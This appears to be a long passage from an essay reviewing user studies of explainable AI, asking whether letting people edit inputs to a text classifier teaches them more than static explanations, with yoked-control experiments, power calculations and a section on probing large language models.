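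Better impressions can make decisions worse. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) had 306 people judge loan applications, first alone and then with advice from a model that was right 70% of the time. A control group saw only the advice. The other groups could also use either a dashboard or a chat window to explore five kinds of explanation, including a what-if tool for changing the applicant's details.

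People with the dashboard or the menu-driven chats found the model easier to understand and predict than the control group did. All the groups with explanations agreed with the model more often than the control group (85% to 89% of the time, compared with 74%), but their decisions were not significantly more accurate. When the model was wrong and people had first answered correctly, they kept their answer 57% of the time in the control group, 29% in the dashboard group, and 11% in a group whose chat ran on a language model.

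He and colleagues also blame an illusion of explanatory depth. But every group that got explanations got interactive ones, so the extra agreement could come from the explanations themselves rather than the interaction. Their test of understanding is also indirect, because it compares the three details participants said had influenced their own decisions with the details that mattered most to the model. Someone who understood the model well but disagreed with it would score badly.

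### Whether people probed enough to learn anything

Supporters of probing can reply that people who barely use a tool cannot learn much from it, and that small experiments can easily miss what they do learn. Participants made little use of the tools in several of these studies. In the bird experiment, they tried an average of 1.93 changes per decision. Schuff and colleagues report how many people never typed anything, but not how much the others typed.

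Liu and colleagues saw the problem before their main experiment, when they watched 15 people work with an early version. Some ignored the interactive console unless prompted, while others played with it for so long that the sessions overran. One participant said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." Another tried it on the first few examples and then felt no need to keep using it.

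The team added a video with an example of how to use the console, and a counter that reminded people how often they had used it. In the main experiment, people with interactive explanations took about 12 minutes, compared with 7 for the others, so many of them probably tried the console. But Liu and colleagues do not report how many people changed an input, or how often.

Some people make little or no use of other interactive tools too. In *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019), six of the 30 people who could ask a tutoring program to explain its hints never did. *Expectation Versus Reality* (2020) describes two attempts to test a system that adapted to what people clicked on a map. In the first, people could read a point's details by hovering over it, and few clicked. The researchers removed that option and tried again with 200 people, but 110 of them still clicked on fewer than five of the thousands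 of points. The results for the other 90 were inconclusive.

The objection about small groups applies to the experiments by Schuff and colleagues and by Nguyen and colleagues, but hardly to the one by Liu and colleagues, which had 216 people per group. That experiment, however, measured decisions. None of the null results comes from an experiment that combined large groups, a test of how well people predict the model, and evidence that they probed it extensively, so these results can't show that probing is useless. They are still evidence against the idea that just giving people a box to type in will help them understand a text classifier much better.

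People who ignore a what-if tool matter to a company deciding whether to add one to its product, because the tool will do nothing for them. But when a researcher wants to know whether probing teaches people anything, those who don't probe dilute the effect being measured. The hotel-review study by Arora and colleagues largely avoided this dilution by making editing the task itself. Liu and colleagues suggest having the program propose changes to the input, since people may find it hard to think of informative ones. That could help people like the participant who didn't know what to do with the console, but they would no longer choose the edits themselves.

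## Is it the choosing that teaches, or the extra examples?

In Cheng and colleagues' admissions experiment, the people who could edit applicants' profiles may have done better because they chose the edits themselves. But they could also see more decisions and compare applicants who differed in only one attribute, and they took longer. Any of these could have raised their scores even if choosing the edits made no difference.

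If people learn from the extra examples, an expert or a program could pick 40 good edits once and print them with their results. That sheet would be a static explanation, and nobody else would need query access. If people learn because they choose the edits themselves, they would learn less from the same sheet.

### The same queries, seen by someone else

Psychologists separate the effect of choosing from the effect of extra examples with a yoked control. One person learns by choosing what to look at, while the experimenter records each choice and its result. A second person then sees the same sequence without choosing any of it. Gureckis and Markant (2012) explain in *Self-Directed Learning* that because both people have seen the same data, any difference in what they learn should come from the choosing.

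In a yoked version of the hotel-review study, one participant would edit reviews as before while another watched each edited version appear with the model's confidence. Both would then take the same test without access to the model. Arora and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues, and Schuff and colleagues did not include watchers, so their experiments can't show whether choosing the edits matters.

The design has its own weaknesses. Gureckis and Markant warn that watchers may find their lack of control distracting, and may lag behind because only the choosers know what comes next. If choosers also decide when to stop, they will stop once they understand, which may be too early for the watchers.

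### What watchers miss

In *Category Learning Through Active Sampling*, Markant and Gureckis (2010) tested 180 students on imaginary television antennas. Each antenna was a circle with a line across it, and it usually received one of two channels. For half of the students, the channel depended on either the size of the circle or the angle of the line, and for the other half it depended on both. Within each half, a third of the students designed antennas and saw which channel each one received, a third saw the antennas that one of these designers had made, and the rest saw random ones. Everyone saw 128 antennas in training and classified 256 others.

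The designers did best whether one feature mattered or both. The test statistics and group sizes imply that a randomly chosen designer would outscore a randomly chosen watcher about 77% of the time. The watchers did no better than the students who saw random antennas, even though they had exactly the examples the designers learned from, so the extra examples probably don't explain the designers' advantage.

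An example that helps one person may not help another. In principle, the most informative antennas lie close to the true boundary between the channels. Designers who made more of these did better on the test. The correlation between distance from the boundary and accuracy was −0.42 when one feature mattered and −0.80 when both did. Watchers who saw more of them did not do better (0.36 and −0.05), but watchers tended to do better when the antennas fell close to where they themselves believed the boundary was.

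*Is it better to select or to receive?* (Markant and Gureckis, 2014) argues that people collect data to test their own hypothesis, and that these data can help them more than they help an onlooker. In the same way, someone who suspects the word "luxury" can test that suspicion by deleting it. An onlooker who suspects "Chicago" sees the same fall in the classifier's confidence but doesn't learn whether "Chicago" matters.

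The antenna experiment does not rule out an effect of extra time. Designers could spend as long as they liked on each antenna, while watchers saw it for a quarter of a second before the channel appeared. Markant and Gureckis considered having the watchers adjust antennas too, but found in a pilot that this made learning much harder for them.

Time is less likely to explain the results of another yoked experiment. It used the circuit board with four coloured lights that Gureckis and Markant describe in their review, and students had to work out which lights switched on which others. Half pressed whichever buttons they liked and could cover a light to take it out of the circuit. Their partners watched a cartoon scientist make the same moves, at three to five seconds each. The choosers got every connection right in 54% of the circuits, compared with 29% for the watchers.

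In a second experiment, the partners pressed the buttons themselves but followed instructions. They got 20% of the circuits entirely right, compared with 49% for the choosers, so the benefit of choosing did not come from physically pressing the buttons. An earlier experiment of this kind found no difference between choosing and following instructions, but the task was so hard that accuracy was below 20% in both groups.

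A third experiment with the lights is more encouraging for the printed sheet. All the students watched the same 40 moves, in either a random or a logical order. In the logical order, the scientist first switched on each light by itself and then made the moves that ruled out the remaining alternatives. Students got 85% of the circuits entirely right with the logical order and 60% with the random one. These figures can't be compared directly with the choosers' results, because this experiment used only two of the four circuits and guaranteed that students saw every move they needed. But they suggest that watchers can learn a lot from someone else's queries if the order makes the purpose of each query clear.

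Some of the benefit of intervening may have little to do with choosing. Lagnado and Sloman (2002), in *Learning Causal Structure*, asked 33 students to work out a system in which temperature affected pressure, and pressure affected whether a rocket launched. The correct conclusion was that temperature makes no further difference once the pressure is known. Eight students gave answers consistent with this after watching 50 trials, and 19 did after 50 trials in which they set the temperature or pressure themselves.

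This comparison was not yoked, so the students saw different data in the two tasks. In later experiments, Lagnado and Sloman (2004), in *The Advantage of Timely Intervention*, ruled out differences in information as the cause of the advantage. They credited timing instead, since people who change something can assume that what follows is the result. This cue should add little for someone editing a review, who already knows that the words determine the prediction and not the other way round.

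Learning how much a word counts is also a different task from working out a circuit. The small yoked experiment in *Differences between Observation and Intervention in Causal Learning* (Saito and Shimazaki, 2014) is a closer parallel. In it, 24 students estimated how often a missile would destroy a tank crossing a minefield, where a mine could also destroy the tank. Half the students decided when to fire, and the other half watched the same launches.

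The two groups gave similar ratings for the missile (p = 0.65), but those who decided when to fire judged the mines more accurately (p = 0.01). If the missile stands for the word someone edits and the mines for the rest of the review, someone who only watches might learn the effect of the edited word about as well as the editor does. But with 12 students per group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference in the missile ratings.

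### How far to trust the advantage of choosing

MacDonald and Frank (2016), in *When does passive learning improve the effectiveness of active learning?*, repeated the antenna experiment online with 196 paid sessions across six groups, and again the watchers did worse than the designers. They report that in the 2014 study by Markant and Gureckis, choosing had no benefit over seeing random examples when the true rule did not match what people expected. In their replication, designers had an advantage whether or not the rule matched expectations.

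MacDonald and Frank also tested whether people learn more by watching first or choosing first. Those who saw random antennas before designing their own improved more than those who did the reverse, and they designed more informative antennas. People may need some idea of how a system works before they can ask good questions about it. For a text classifier, this suggests showing people a few reviews with their predictions before letting them use the text box.

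The Psychonomic Society's *Why is self-directed study more effective than “following along”?* describes a consistent advantage for choosers in yoked experiments on rules and causes. But a similar consensus about learning physical skills has come under serious doubt. Many experiments on physical skills let some learners control part of their practice and yoke others to those choices. Individually, they suggest a clear benefit from choosing. *Meta-analytic findings of the self-controlled motor learning literature* (McKay, Yantha and colleagues, 2022) combined their results while checking for selective publication, and its subtitle calls this literature "underpowered, biased, and lacking evidential value". Learning a movement is very different from learning about a classifier, but the warning about small yoked experiments is relevant to several of those above.

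### Edits that confirm the wrong idea

Choosing helps only if people choose informative tests, and they often don't. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. A typical guess was "even numbers going up by two". Someone with this guess might propose 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and be told each time that the numbers fitted. The actual rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Every set that fitted the guess also fitted the rule, so these tests could never expose the mistake. Proposing 1, 2, 3 would have exposed it, because that set fits the rule but not the guess.

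Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha showed in 1987 that it is often sensible to test cases that fit one's guess. Suppose that 100 words in a vocabulary of 5,000 push a model strongly towards "fake", and that an editor suspects 100 words and is right about half of them. Testing a suspected word has a 50% chance of revealing a mistake. Testing one of the other 4,900 has only about a 1% chance, because the editor has missed only 50 of them. When cues are rare, people learn more by testing their suspicions than by trying other words at random.

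The strategy fails when the guess is too narrow. Take an invented logistic regression in which "my" has a weight of 0.8 towards fake, and none of the other words that change in the edits below has any weight. A review begins "My husband and I loved the suite", and the model is 76.9% confident that it is fake. An editor suspects that the model looks for mentions of a spouse. The table shows five possible edits, each made to the original review:

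| Edit | Confidence in "fake" | Expected if spouses matter | Expected if "my" matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change "My husband and I" to "We" | 59.9% | Falls | Falls |
| Change "husband" to "wife" | 76.9% | No change | No change |
| Add "The staff greeted my husband" | 88.1% | Rises | Rises |
| Delete only "My" | 59.9% | No change | Falls |
| Change "husband" to "friend" | 76.9% | Falls | No change |

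An editor who makes only the first three edits will find that every result fits the spouse theory. Two of these edits change "my" and "husband" together, so they can't show which word is responsible. The third changes only "husband", but replaces it with "wife", another spouse, so it doesn't test the theory. This editor would wrongly expect "his wife" to count towards fake and "my suitcase" not to.

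Deleting only "My", or changing "husband" to "friend", is enough to refute the theory. The shortened opening, "Husband and I loved the suite", is normal in an online review. But changing one word at a time can miss two words that hide each other's effects.

In a yoked experiment, a watcher would see the same three uninformative edits as the chooser and could be misled in the same way. Well-chosen edits supplied by someone else avoid this problem, which is a reason to supply examples even if choosing has other benefits.

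### Fifty pictures chosen by someone else

The best evidence for supplied examples comes from a study of pictures by Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* They tested whether explanations help people discover what a model relies on any better than comparing inputs with predictions does. They generated pictures of two imaginary animals, each made of eight blocks. Peeky has one pair of legs moved inwards, and Stretchy has them moved outwards. They also related colour and block shape to the type of animal, so that these features would help a neural network tell the animals apart.

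Because Sixt and colleagues generated the pictures, they could change one attribute at a time and measure the effect on the trained network. The network relied most on the legs, then colour, then shape. Changing the background or the animal's posture sometimes flipped a prediction, but in no consistent direction.

They recruited 240 people and randomly gave each of them one of three displays, all with the same number of pictures:

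- A plain grid sorted 50 pictures into five columns, from those the network was very certain were Peekies to those it was very certain were Stretchies.
- Counterfactuals showed a picture changing step by step as the network's output moved from one animal to the other.
- Concept-based explanations highlighted the parts of pictures that matched patterns an algorithm had found inside the network.

Participants then judged whether each of the five attributes was relevant to the network. The table gives the percentage of correct answers among the 192 people whom Sixt and colleagues included in the analysis:

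| Display | People | Legs | Colour | Shape | Background | Posture | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grid | 71 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 93.0 | 95.8 | 70.4 | 80.8 |
| Counterfactuals | 62 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 90.3 | 79.0 | 71.0 | 84.5 |
| Concepts | 59 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 18.6 | 32.2 | 32.2 |

The plain grid clearly beat the concept-based explanations (p < 0.001). People with concepts did worse than random guessing, and even worse than calling every attribute irrelevant, which would have scored 40%. The highlights seem to have misled these participants. One complained that the highlights always covered at least the whole animal, and another could not tell whether a highlighted animal mattered for its colour, its shape or its rotation.

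Counterfactuals and the plain grid did not differ significantly overall (p = 0.44). Counterfactuals helped people recognise that the legs and colour mattered, but made them worse at recognising that the background didn't. Sixt and colleagues had not planned these comparisons by attribute, though they corrected for the number of tests.

Nobody in this experiment chose or edited a picture. People with the plain grid still judged four out of five attributes correctly, so they evidently learned a lot from inputs and predictions that someone else had selected. This favours the view that people learn mostly from the examples themselves. But the experiment had no group that could edit the pictures, so it can't rule out that choosing would have helped too. Editing would have been most likely to help with colour, because a participant could have changed an animal from blue to red and left everything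 else alone.

The results for colour also suggest that the kind of comparison matters. All the displays had the same number of pictures, but in the plain grid two animals usually differed in many ways at once. Across all the displays, many participants expected every picture to fit a hypothesis. Most of them missed the role of colour because they could see blue and red animals of both types. Each row of counterfactuals started from one picture and changed mainly the attributes the network used, which made the change in colour easier to notice.

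Even these rows were not perfectly controlled, because the background changed very slightly along with the relevant attributes. Of the 21 people who mentioned this, 12 concluded that the background mattered. They made the same kind of mistake as the editor who changed "my" and "husband" together, although here the program had made the edits.

Sixt and colleagues excluded 48 people whose written answers looked copied or showed a serious misunderstanding: 9 with the grid, 18 with counterfactuals and 21 with concepts. If the explanations caused some of the confusion, excluding these people made the explanations look better than they were, so the exclusions probably don't account for the grid's good result.

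### When people get the controls

If choosing does help, the next question is how much choice to give people. In the bird study, *Interactivity x Explainability*, 24 people could edit a picture, filter an explanation or add labels to it. Editing was the most open option. Six menus each offered two versions of one part of the bird, such as a red or a blue wing, giving 64 possible pictures.

Half of the participants found the editing overwhelming. Eleven struggled to separate the effects of different edits, and nine mentioned the large number of possible pictures. Participants liked the more limited controls better. A slider let them reduce the amount of information, and labels appeared only when they pointed at something. Overall, they significantly preferred the labels to both the editing and the static display.

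Most participants edited methodically. In 61 of the 72 editing trials, they made one change at a time and restored the original before trying the next. So people can test changes separately when the controls make that easy. A text box makes it harder, because a natural edit such as changing "My husband and I" to "We" replaces four words, and the editor has to remember to put them back.

Twenty participants found editing useful for understanding the model's reasoning in general. Six used it to clear up something that had confused them in a static explanation. But participants had only about two minutes with each display, the explanations were mock-ups, and nobody had to predict the model's output on new pictures. The study therefore shows how people use such controls and what they think of them, but not how much they learn about a model.

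*Interactivity x Explainability* recommends limiting how many edits are possible and perhaps preventing people from making more than one at a time. A one-at-a-time rule would have stopped the editor from changing "my" and "husband" together, but it would also stop anyone from deleting two words at once to find out whether either alone is enough for the label. A better compromise for text might be to start with single-word edits, mark what has changed, and let people combine edits once they have a reason to.

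## Do guessing and editing tests measure understanding?

Researchers' conclusions about what people have learned about a model can depend on the test they use. In the hotel-review study by Arora and colleagues, the global cue words were the best explanation for helping participants edit reviews to change BERT's predictions, more than doubling the share they flipped at test. But the cue words did not help participants guess BERT's labels.

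Arora and colleagues recommend the editing scores for later studies, partly because these scores distinguished the explanations from one another and the guesses did not. But a test can distinguish explanations without measuring understanding, so this is not a good enough reason to prefer the editing scores.

### Why a flip takes less knowledge than a guess

Their better reason is that editing gives credit for partial knowledge. Take an invented linear model that adds up the weights of the words in a review and predicts "fake" if the total is above zero:

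| Word | my | husband | luxury | location | bathroom | floor | small | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | +0.8 | +0.9 | +0.6 | −0.7 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +0.4 |

A participant has learned that "husband" counts towards fake and that "location" and "bathroom" count towards genuine. The review contains all three words, so the participant goes by the majority and guesses "genuine". The screen then shows that the model predicted "fake". The participant changes "husband" to "partner", which has no weight in this model. The total falls to −0.5 and the prediction flips to "genuine". The participant has passed the editing test with the same knowledge that led to the wrong guess.

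To guess the label, a person needs to know whether the whole sum is above or below zero, and any word they don't know about could change that. To flip the label, they only have to move the sum past zero, and the screen already shows them which direction to move it. One or two words are enough if the sum starts close to zero. A review that the model classifies as fake with 96.8% confidence has a sum of about 3.4, and flipping it would take five extra mentions of "location".

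Partial knowledge does help with guessing, and a formula gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose the words a person knows account for a share $q$ of the variation in the total from one review to the next. If the totals follow a bell curve centred on zero, someone who goes by these words alone will guess correctly with probability

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{q}$$

This gives 60% correct if the known words account for 10% of the variation, 67% if they account for 25%, and 75% if they account for 50%. People in the hotel-review study guessed correctly about 57% of the time without any explanation, which corresponds to a $q$ of about 5%. If they then learned words that accounted for another 10% of the variation, and made the best use of them, their score would rise by only five or six percentage points.

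Editing tests also allow partial credit, whereas a guess is either right or wrong. An edit that lowers the model's confidence from 90% to 70% counts for something even though the label stays the same. But near 100%, the same change in the model's total moves the confidence less, so researchers would do better to score the change in the total, which for a linear model doesn't depend on the starting confidence.

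### What a successful edit can hide

A participant with the list of cue words could type "location" into a review, watch the confidence fall and try the next word, without knowing how the model weighs a whole review. Participants could use the same trial and error during the test, so a good editing score may show only that someone remembered a few words and was willing to experiment.

Edited reviews may also be unlike the ones the model normally receives. The rules required edits to preserve the story and the grammar, but a review can meet both requirements and still mention the location far more often than a real guest would. What someone learns about BERT from such texts can be true but may not help much with ordinary reviews like those used in the guessing test.

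Practice may explain why people learned to use the cue words for editing and not for guessing. Participants edited each review several times but guessed only once, and a flip paid twice as much as a correct guess. Practice alone can't explain why the cue words helped, because every group had these conditions.

In *Prediction, Explanation, and Control*, Tikhonov and DeDeo (2023) tested how far such skills carry over. Participants exchanged emojis with a chatbot that had four possible messages. The chatbot's next message depended on its last one and on which of two emojis the participant sent. After 45 free exchanges, some people had to predict the next message, and others had to pick the emoji most likely to produce a given message. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. With a chatbot whose replies often involved chance, people picked the right emoji 69%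 of the time but predicted the right message only 49% of the time, although both tasks relied on the same probabilities. So people can steer a system they can't predict. Tikhonov and DeDeo suspect that the free exchanges were better practice for steering, a concern that also applies to the hotel reviews.

Their later experiment is more favourable to editing. They trained each of 210 people on one task, with feedback, and then tested them on the others without it. People trained to steer the chatbot could also predict its messages and identify what had caused them. Training in prediction carried over less reliably. The abstract reports no transfer from it, while the results section describes some transfer to steering. But this chatbot has only eight combinations of message and emoji, so anyone who can steer it well has learned most of what there is to know about it, unlike someone who has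 learned 20 words of a hotel-review classifier.

### How small a gain the guessing test could detect

The unchanged guesses might also mean that the study was too small to detect an improvement. Each group had 25 people who made 30 guesses, or 750 guesses in all. If the guesses are independent and 57% are correct, the standard error of a group's score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.57\times 0.43}{750}}\approx 1.8\text{ points}$$

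The standard error of the difference between two groups is √2 times the standard error for one group, or about 2.6 points, so the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × 2.6, or about 5 points. Most of the intervals that Arora and colleagues report for BERT are about this wide.

A true difference of 5 points would still be missed about half the time, because the measured difference would fall below the margin as often as above it. Researchers usually aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018) describes as a compromise between certainty and cost. An 80% chance requires a true difference of 2.8 standard errors, or about 7 points here.

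The highlights from BERT's linear student raised correct guesses by 3.4 points, with an interval from −2.0 to 8.8, so they could be useless or could produce a gain of almost nine points. If the true gain is 3.4 points, a study of this size had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting it. A reliable test would need about 110 people per group. This result is therefore not evidence that the highlights don't help people predict the model.

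The result for the cue words is more informative. Their effect on guesses was −1.7 points (interval −6.9 to 3.6), so a large average gain is unlikely. The average includes the earliest guesses, so a gain of up to about 7 points in the second half of the session is still possible. Even so, the two tests seem to disagree about the cue words. They may not disagree about the student's highlights, because guesses and flips both improved a little and neither improvement was reliable.

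The same reasoning applies to the text-box experiment by Schuff and colleagues, which also had groups of 25, with 20 predictions per person. Among people without explanations, the estimated benefit of the box was 2 points, with a standard error of 3. A comparison of this size can reliably detect only a benefit of about 8 points or more, and confirming one of 2 points would take several hundred people per group. Across all three display formats, the estimated effects were roughly +2, −2 and +3 points, an average of 1 point with a margin of error of about 3.5. The combined estimate makes a large benefit unlikely in that experiment, which no single pair of groups could show.

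Few researchers do this arithmetic in advance. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2023) found that 88.1% of 126 quantitative user studies reported no power analysis, the calculation of how likely a study is to detect an effect of a given size. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) reports a similar problem in language research, where most human evaluations use too few test items or raters. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) recommends that researchers report, alongside their results, the smallest difference they could have detected, because a failure to find a difference often means the study was small.

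### A guessing test that did separate explanations

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, by Gregor Baer and colleagues, describes an experiment in which the quality of an explanation clearly affected people's guesses. The 200 participants saw lines that each had a peak or a valley hidden among random ups and downs. A simulated classifier labelled a line A if it had a peak and B if it had a valley. A heatmap marked the part of the line that supposedly determined the label. One group saw a fully correct heatmap, but for the other groups the researchers shifted it to cover only part of the real peak or valley. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the labels of 20 more with the heatmap but no feedback. They also described the pattern they thought the classifier used.

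| Overlap of the heatmap with the real feature | People | Correct predictions | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

People shown heatmaps with 70% or 55% overlap did clearly worse than people shown a fully correct heatmap, and hardly better than chance. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, with a difference of 6.6 points and an interval from −1.7 to 14.8. Baer and colleagues planned groups large enough to detect a difference of 8.6 points, but scores varied more than they expected, so this comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more.

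This task avoided the main difficulty of guessing in the hotel-review study because the label depended on one feature, so participants who found it did not have to add up the effects of several features. The heatmap also stayed on the screen during the test. Guessing tests can therefore detect the effect of an explanation when the model's rule is simple and people can still consult the explanation. However, every group had a heatmap, so the experiment measures how much errors in an explanation worsen people's guesses and does not directly compare having an explanation with having none.

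The averages don't show how much people differed. In the group with fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 people got at least 80% of the predictions right, while many others stayed near chance. Only 12 of these 23 named the right pattern; nine named a wrong one and two named none. Baer and colleagues point out that some may have known the pattern but found it hard to put into words. But it is also possible to predict a model's outputs well while holding a false belief about how it works. A good guessing score therefore doesn't guarantee understanding, and neither does a good editing score.

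The split also shows why counting guesses can exaggerate how much evidence a study has. The people with fully correct heatmaps made 1,020 predictions, which would give a standard error of 1.4 points if the predictions were independent. The actual standard error was 3.3 points because some people had worked out the task and others hadn't. If the hotel-review participants differed from one another this much, even a gain of 7 points would have been hard to detect.

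Inaccurate highlights could partly explain why LIME gave so little help to people who worked with BERT, but not the weak results for the logistic regression, whose highlighted coefficients were exact.

### Other choices that change the result

A test that keeps explanations on screen measures whether people can use them, while a test that removes them measures what people have learned from them. Arora and colleagues removed them at test because an explanation can give away the model's answer. The logistic regression's coefficients greatly increased the flip rate in training but barely changed it at test, so the training results alone would have made the coefficients look very successful. Baer and colleagues could leave their explanations on screen during the test because the heatmap showed where to look without showing whether there was a peak or a valley.

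Forgetting probably doesn't explain the lost advantage, because training and test reviews alternated. Forgetting was a bigger problem for Hase and Bansal, who tested people only after all the training. Neither experiment measured what people still knew days later, which is what matters for someone who learns about a model once and then works with it for months.

Scoring people's guesses before training helps account for chance differences between groups at the start. But a score based on 30 guesses is noisy, since chance typically shifts it by about 9 percentage points up or down. Subtracting it from the final score can add more noise than it removes. Adjusting the final scores statistically is safer, because the adjustment weights the earlier scores by how well they predict the final ones.

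People's own opinions about the right answer can also affect their guesses, as may have happened with the restaurant reviews that Schuff and colleagues used. Nobody has an opinion about whether a jagged line belongs to class A, so scores well above 50% on that task must come from the training and the heatmap. The task is unlike real use, though, because users of a text classifier do have opinions about texts. A compromise is to use real reviews but include only those on which untrained people do no better than chance.

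### A study that could settle the question

No existing experiment compares probing with static explanations on text while also controlling for time and for who chooses the edits. One that did could train five groups on the same 20 hotel reviews, using BERT as the classifier:

- **Examples only:** People see each review with the model's prediction and confidence, and read further reviews with their predictions in the time left over.
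- **Static:** People see the same material with fixed highlights from the linear student and its cue words.
- **Probing:** People edit the reviews and see the new predictions, without explanations.
- **Combined:** People edit the reviews with the highlights and cue words on screen.
- **Yoked:** Each person watches the edits and results of a partner in the probing group, at the same pace.

Everyone would spend exactly three minutes on each review. People would keep editing after a flip, so that those with good explanations got as much practice as the rest. Comparing the static and probing groups would answer the main question. Comparing the combined and probing groups would show what explanations add for people who can already edit, and comparing the probing and yoked groups would show whether choosing the edits matters. Comparing the other groups with the first would show whether any of these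 aids is better than reading examples.

Before recruiting participants, researchers should check that the explanations contain information that helps answer the test questions. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, do this by training a program on the information participants would see and testing whether it can answer the same questions. When one explanation helped the programs much more than another, it also tended to help people more. A program can't replace participants, because people get tired and misread charts, but it can identify explanations that are unlikely to help.

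All participants would make 20 guesses before training. Afterwards they would take three tests without explanations or access to the model, so that nobody could look up an answer, as people may have done in the admissions experiment:

1. They guess the model's label for 40 unedited reviews, chosen so that untrained people get about half of them right.
2. They see 20 reviews with the model's predictions and say what it will predict after an edit made by the researchers. Some edits change one word and others change two.
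3. They edit 20 more reviews to flip the prediction, with at most five changed words and a single submission for each. They get no feedback, so trial and error can't help. The score is the change in the model's total before it becomes a probability, and other readers check that the edited reviews still sound natural.

The order of the tests would vary from person to person. A week later everyone would take them again with new reviews.

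The number of participants needed depends on the smallest gain worth detecting. To detect a gain of 5 points on the first test, the study would need about 100 people per group if their true ability to predict the model typically varied by 10 points around the average. If it varied as much as it did among the people with fully correct heatmaps, the study would need about 320 per group. Even with unlimited guesses per person, the smaller variation would still require 63 people per group. *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models* (Kumle, Võ and Draschkow, 2021) explains how to make such estimates by simulating new experiments from the data of an earlier one. The data from the hotel-review study would be a good starting point.

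The researchers should include everyone they assigned to a group in the analysis, even people who hardly edited anything. They should call two methods equally good only if the whole interval around the difference lies within 5 points of zero. The hotel-review study cost about $4,000 for 173 people in 90-minute sessions. At that rate, two-hour sessions with 500 people would cost about $15,000, not including the tests a week later.

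## Do the findings hold for large language models?

In the hotel-review and admissions experiments, people edited inputs to models that always gave the same answer to the same input. Today, someone can instead sort reviews by giving a large language model an instruction such as "Is this hotel review genuine or fake? Answer in one word." Anyone who can type can then probe the classifier by rewording the review. They can also reword the instruction, but that in effect creates a new classifier, so what they learned under the old wording may no longer hold.

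The results of editing a review are harder to interpret with a large language model, because the model may label the same review differently each time. The explanation people get is also often a reason written by the model instead of word scores.

### When the same review gets different labels

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and normally picks one at random according to these probabilities. Suppose it answers "fake" 70% of the time for the angry hotel review and "genuine" 30% of the time. An editor submits the review once and gets "fake", then deletes "My" and gets "genuine". The editor can't tell from these two answers whether the deletion caused the change, because the model could have answered "genuine" without it.

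If the deletion made no difference, the second answer would still be "genuine" 30% of the time. If it mattered enough to lower the probability of "fake" to 40%, the second answer would be "genuine" 60% of the time. The editor's result is therefore only twice as likely if "My" matters this much as if it doesn't matter at all. Someone who gave such a large effect a 10% chance beforehand should now give it about 18%.

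Trying several edits makes the problem worse. If an editor makes seven edits that have no effect, the chance that at least one returns "genuine" is $1-0.7^7$, or about 92%. Participants in the hotel-review study made 7.5 edits per review on average, and editing stopped at the first flip. With a model like this one, many would have succeeded by luck and credited their last edit.

The remedy is to run each version many times and compare how often "fake" comes up. With $n$ runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is

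$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times 0.3}{n}+\frac{0.4\times 0.6}{n}}$$

With 10 runs of each version, the 95% margin of error for the difference is about 42 percentage points, which is larger than the 30-point effect. An 80% chance of detecting that effect would require about 40 runs of each version, and the same chance of detecting a drop from 70% to 60% would require about 350. That is too many to do by hand, but a program could easily do it. A what-if tool for a language model should therefore show "fake in 28 of 40 runs" instead of a single label.

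If the model's probabilities are available and the label is the first word of its answer, one query is enough to get the label's probability. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) do this in *FIND* with a language model that has to answer 1 or 0. They divide the probability of 1 by the combined probability of 1 and 0. This is less simple when the model reasons in writing before it answers, because the label's probability depends on the reasoning, which can differ from run to run.

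Many tools can also make the model always pick the most probable word. Repeated runs then usually give the same answer, but an edit that lowers the probability of "fake" from 95% to 55% appears to have no effect, because "fake" is still the most probable word. Participants in the admissions experiment had the same difficulty when they saw only the model's decision.

Random answers also limit how well anyone can score on a prediction test. Someone who knew the model calls this review fake 70% of the time would guess "fake" and still be wrong in 30% of runs. A fairer test would ask which label the model gives more often, or how often it gives each. People may not notice the randomness on their own, since the noisy classifiers Schuff and colleagues tested felt about as predictable as the exact one.

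### Reasons the model writes itself

A language model generates the reason for its label the same way it generates the label, one word at a time. Only reasoning generated before the label can influence it, because the model then uses that text when generating the label, and even this reasoning may leave out something important. An editor can check a stated reason by changing the input. For example, if the stated reason for calling the review fake is the complaint about rude staff, the editor can delete the complaint and run the review another 40 times.

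In June 2026, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, by Hong and Roth, compared such reasons with feature attributions for three fairly small models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. For some questions, the passage contained no answer, and the correct response was "NA".

A program computed the attributions by altering parts of the passage and measuring how the probability of the model's answer changed. The result was then put into words with a template, for example "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by the sentence that mattered most. The models also wrote their own reasons, before or after answering.

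No people took part. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, saw a model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to a second question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions, over 1,204 pairs of questions:

| Explanation | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
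|---|---|---|---|
| Model's reasoning before answering | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Model's reason after answering | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Attribution reworded by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

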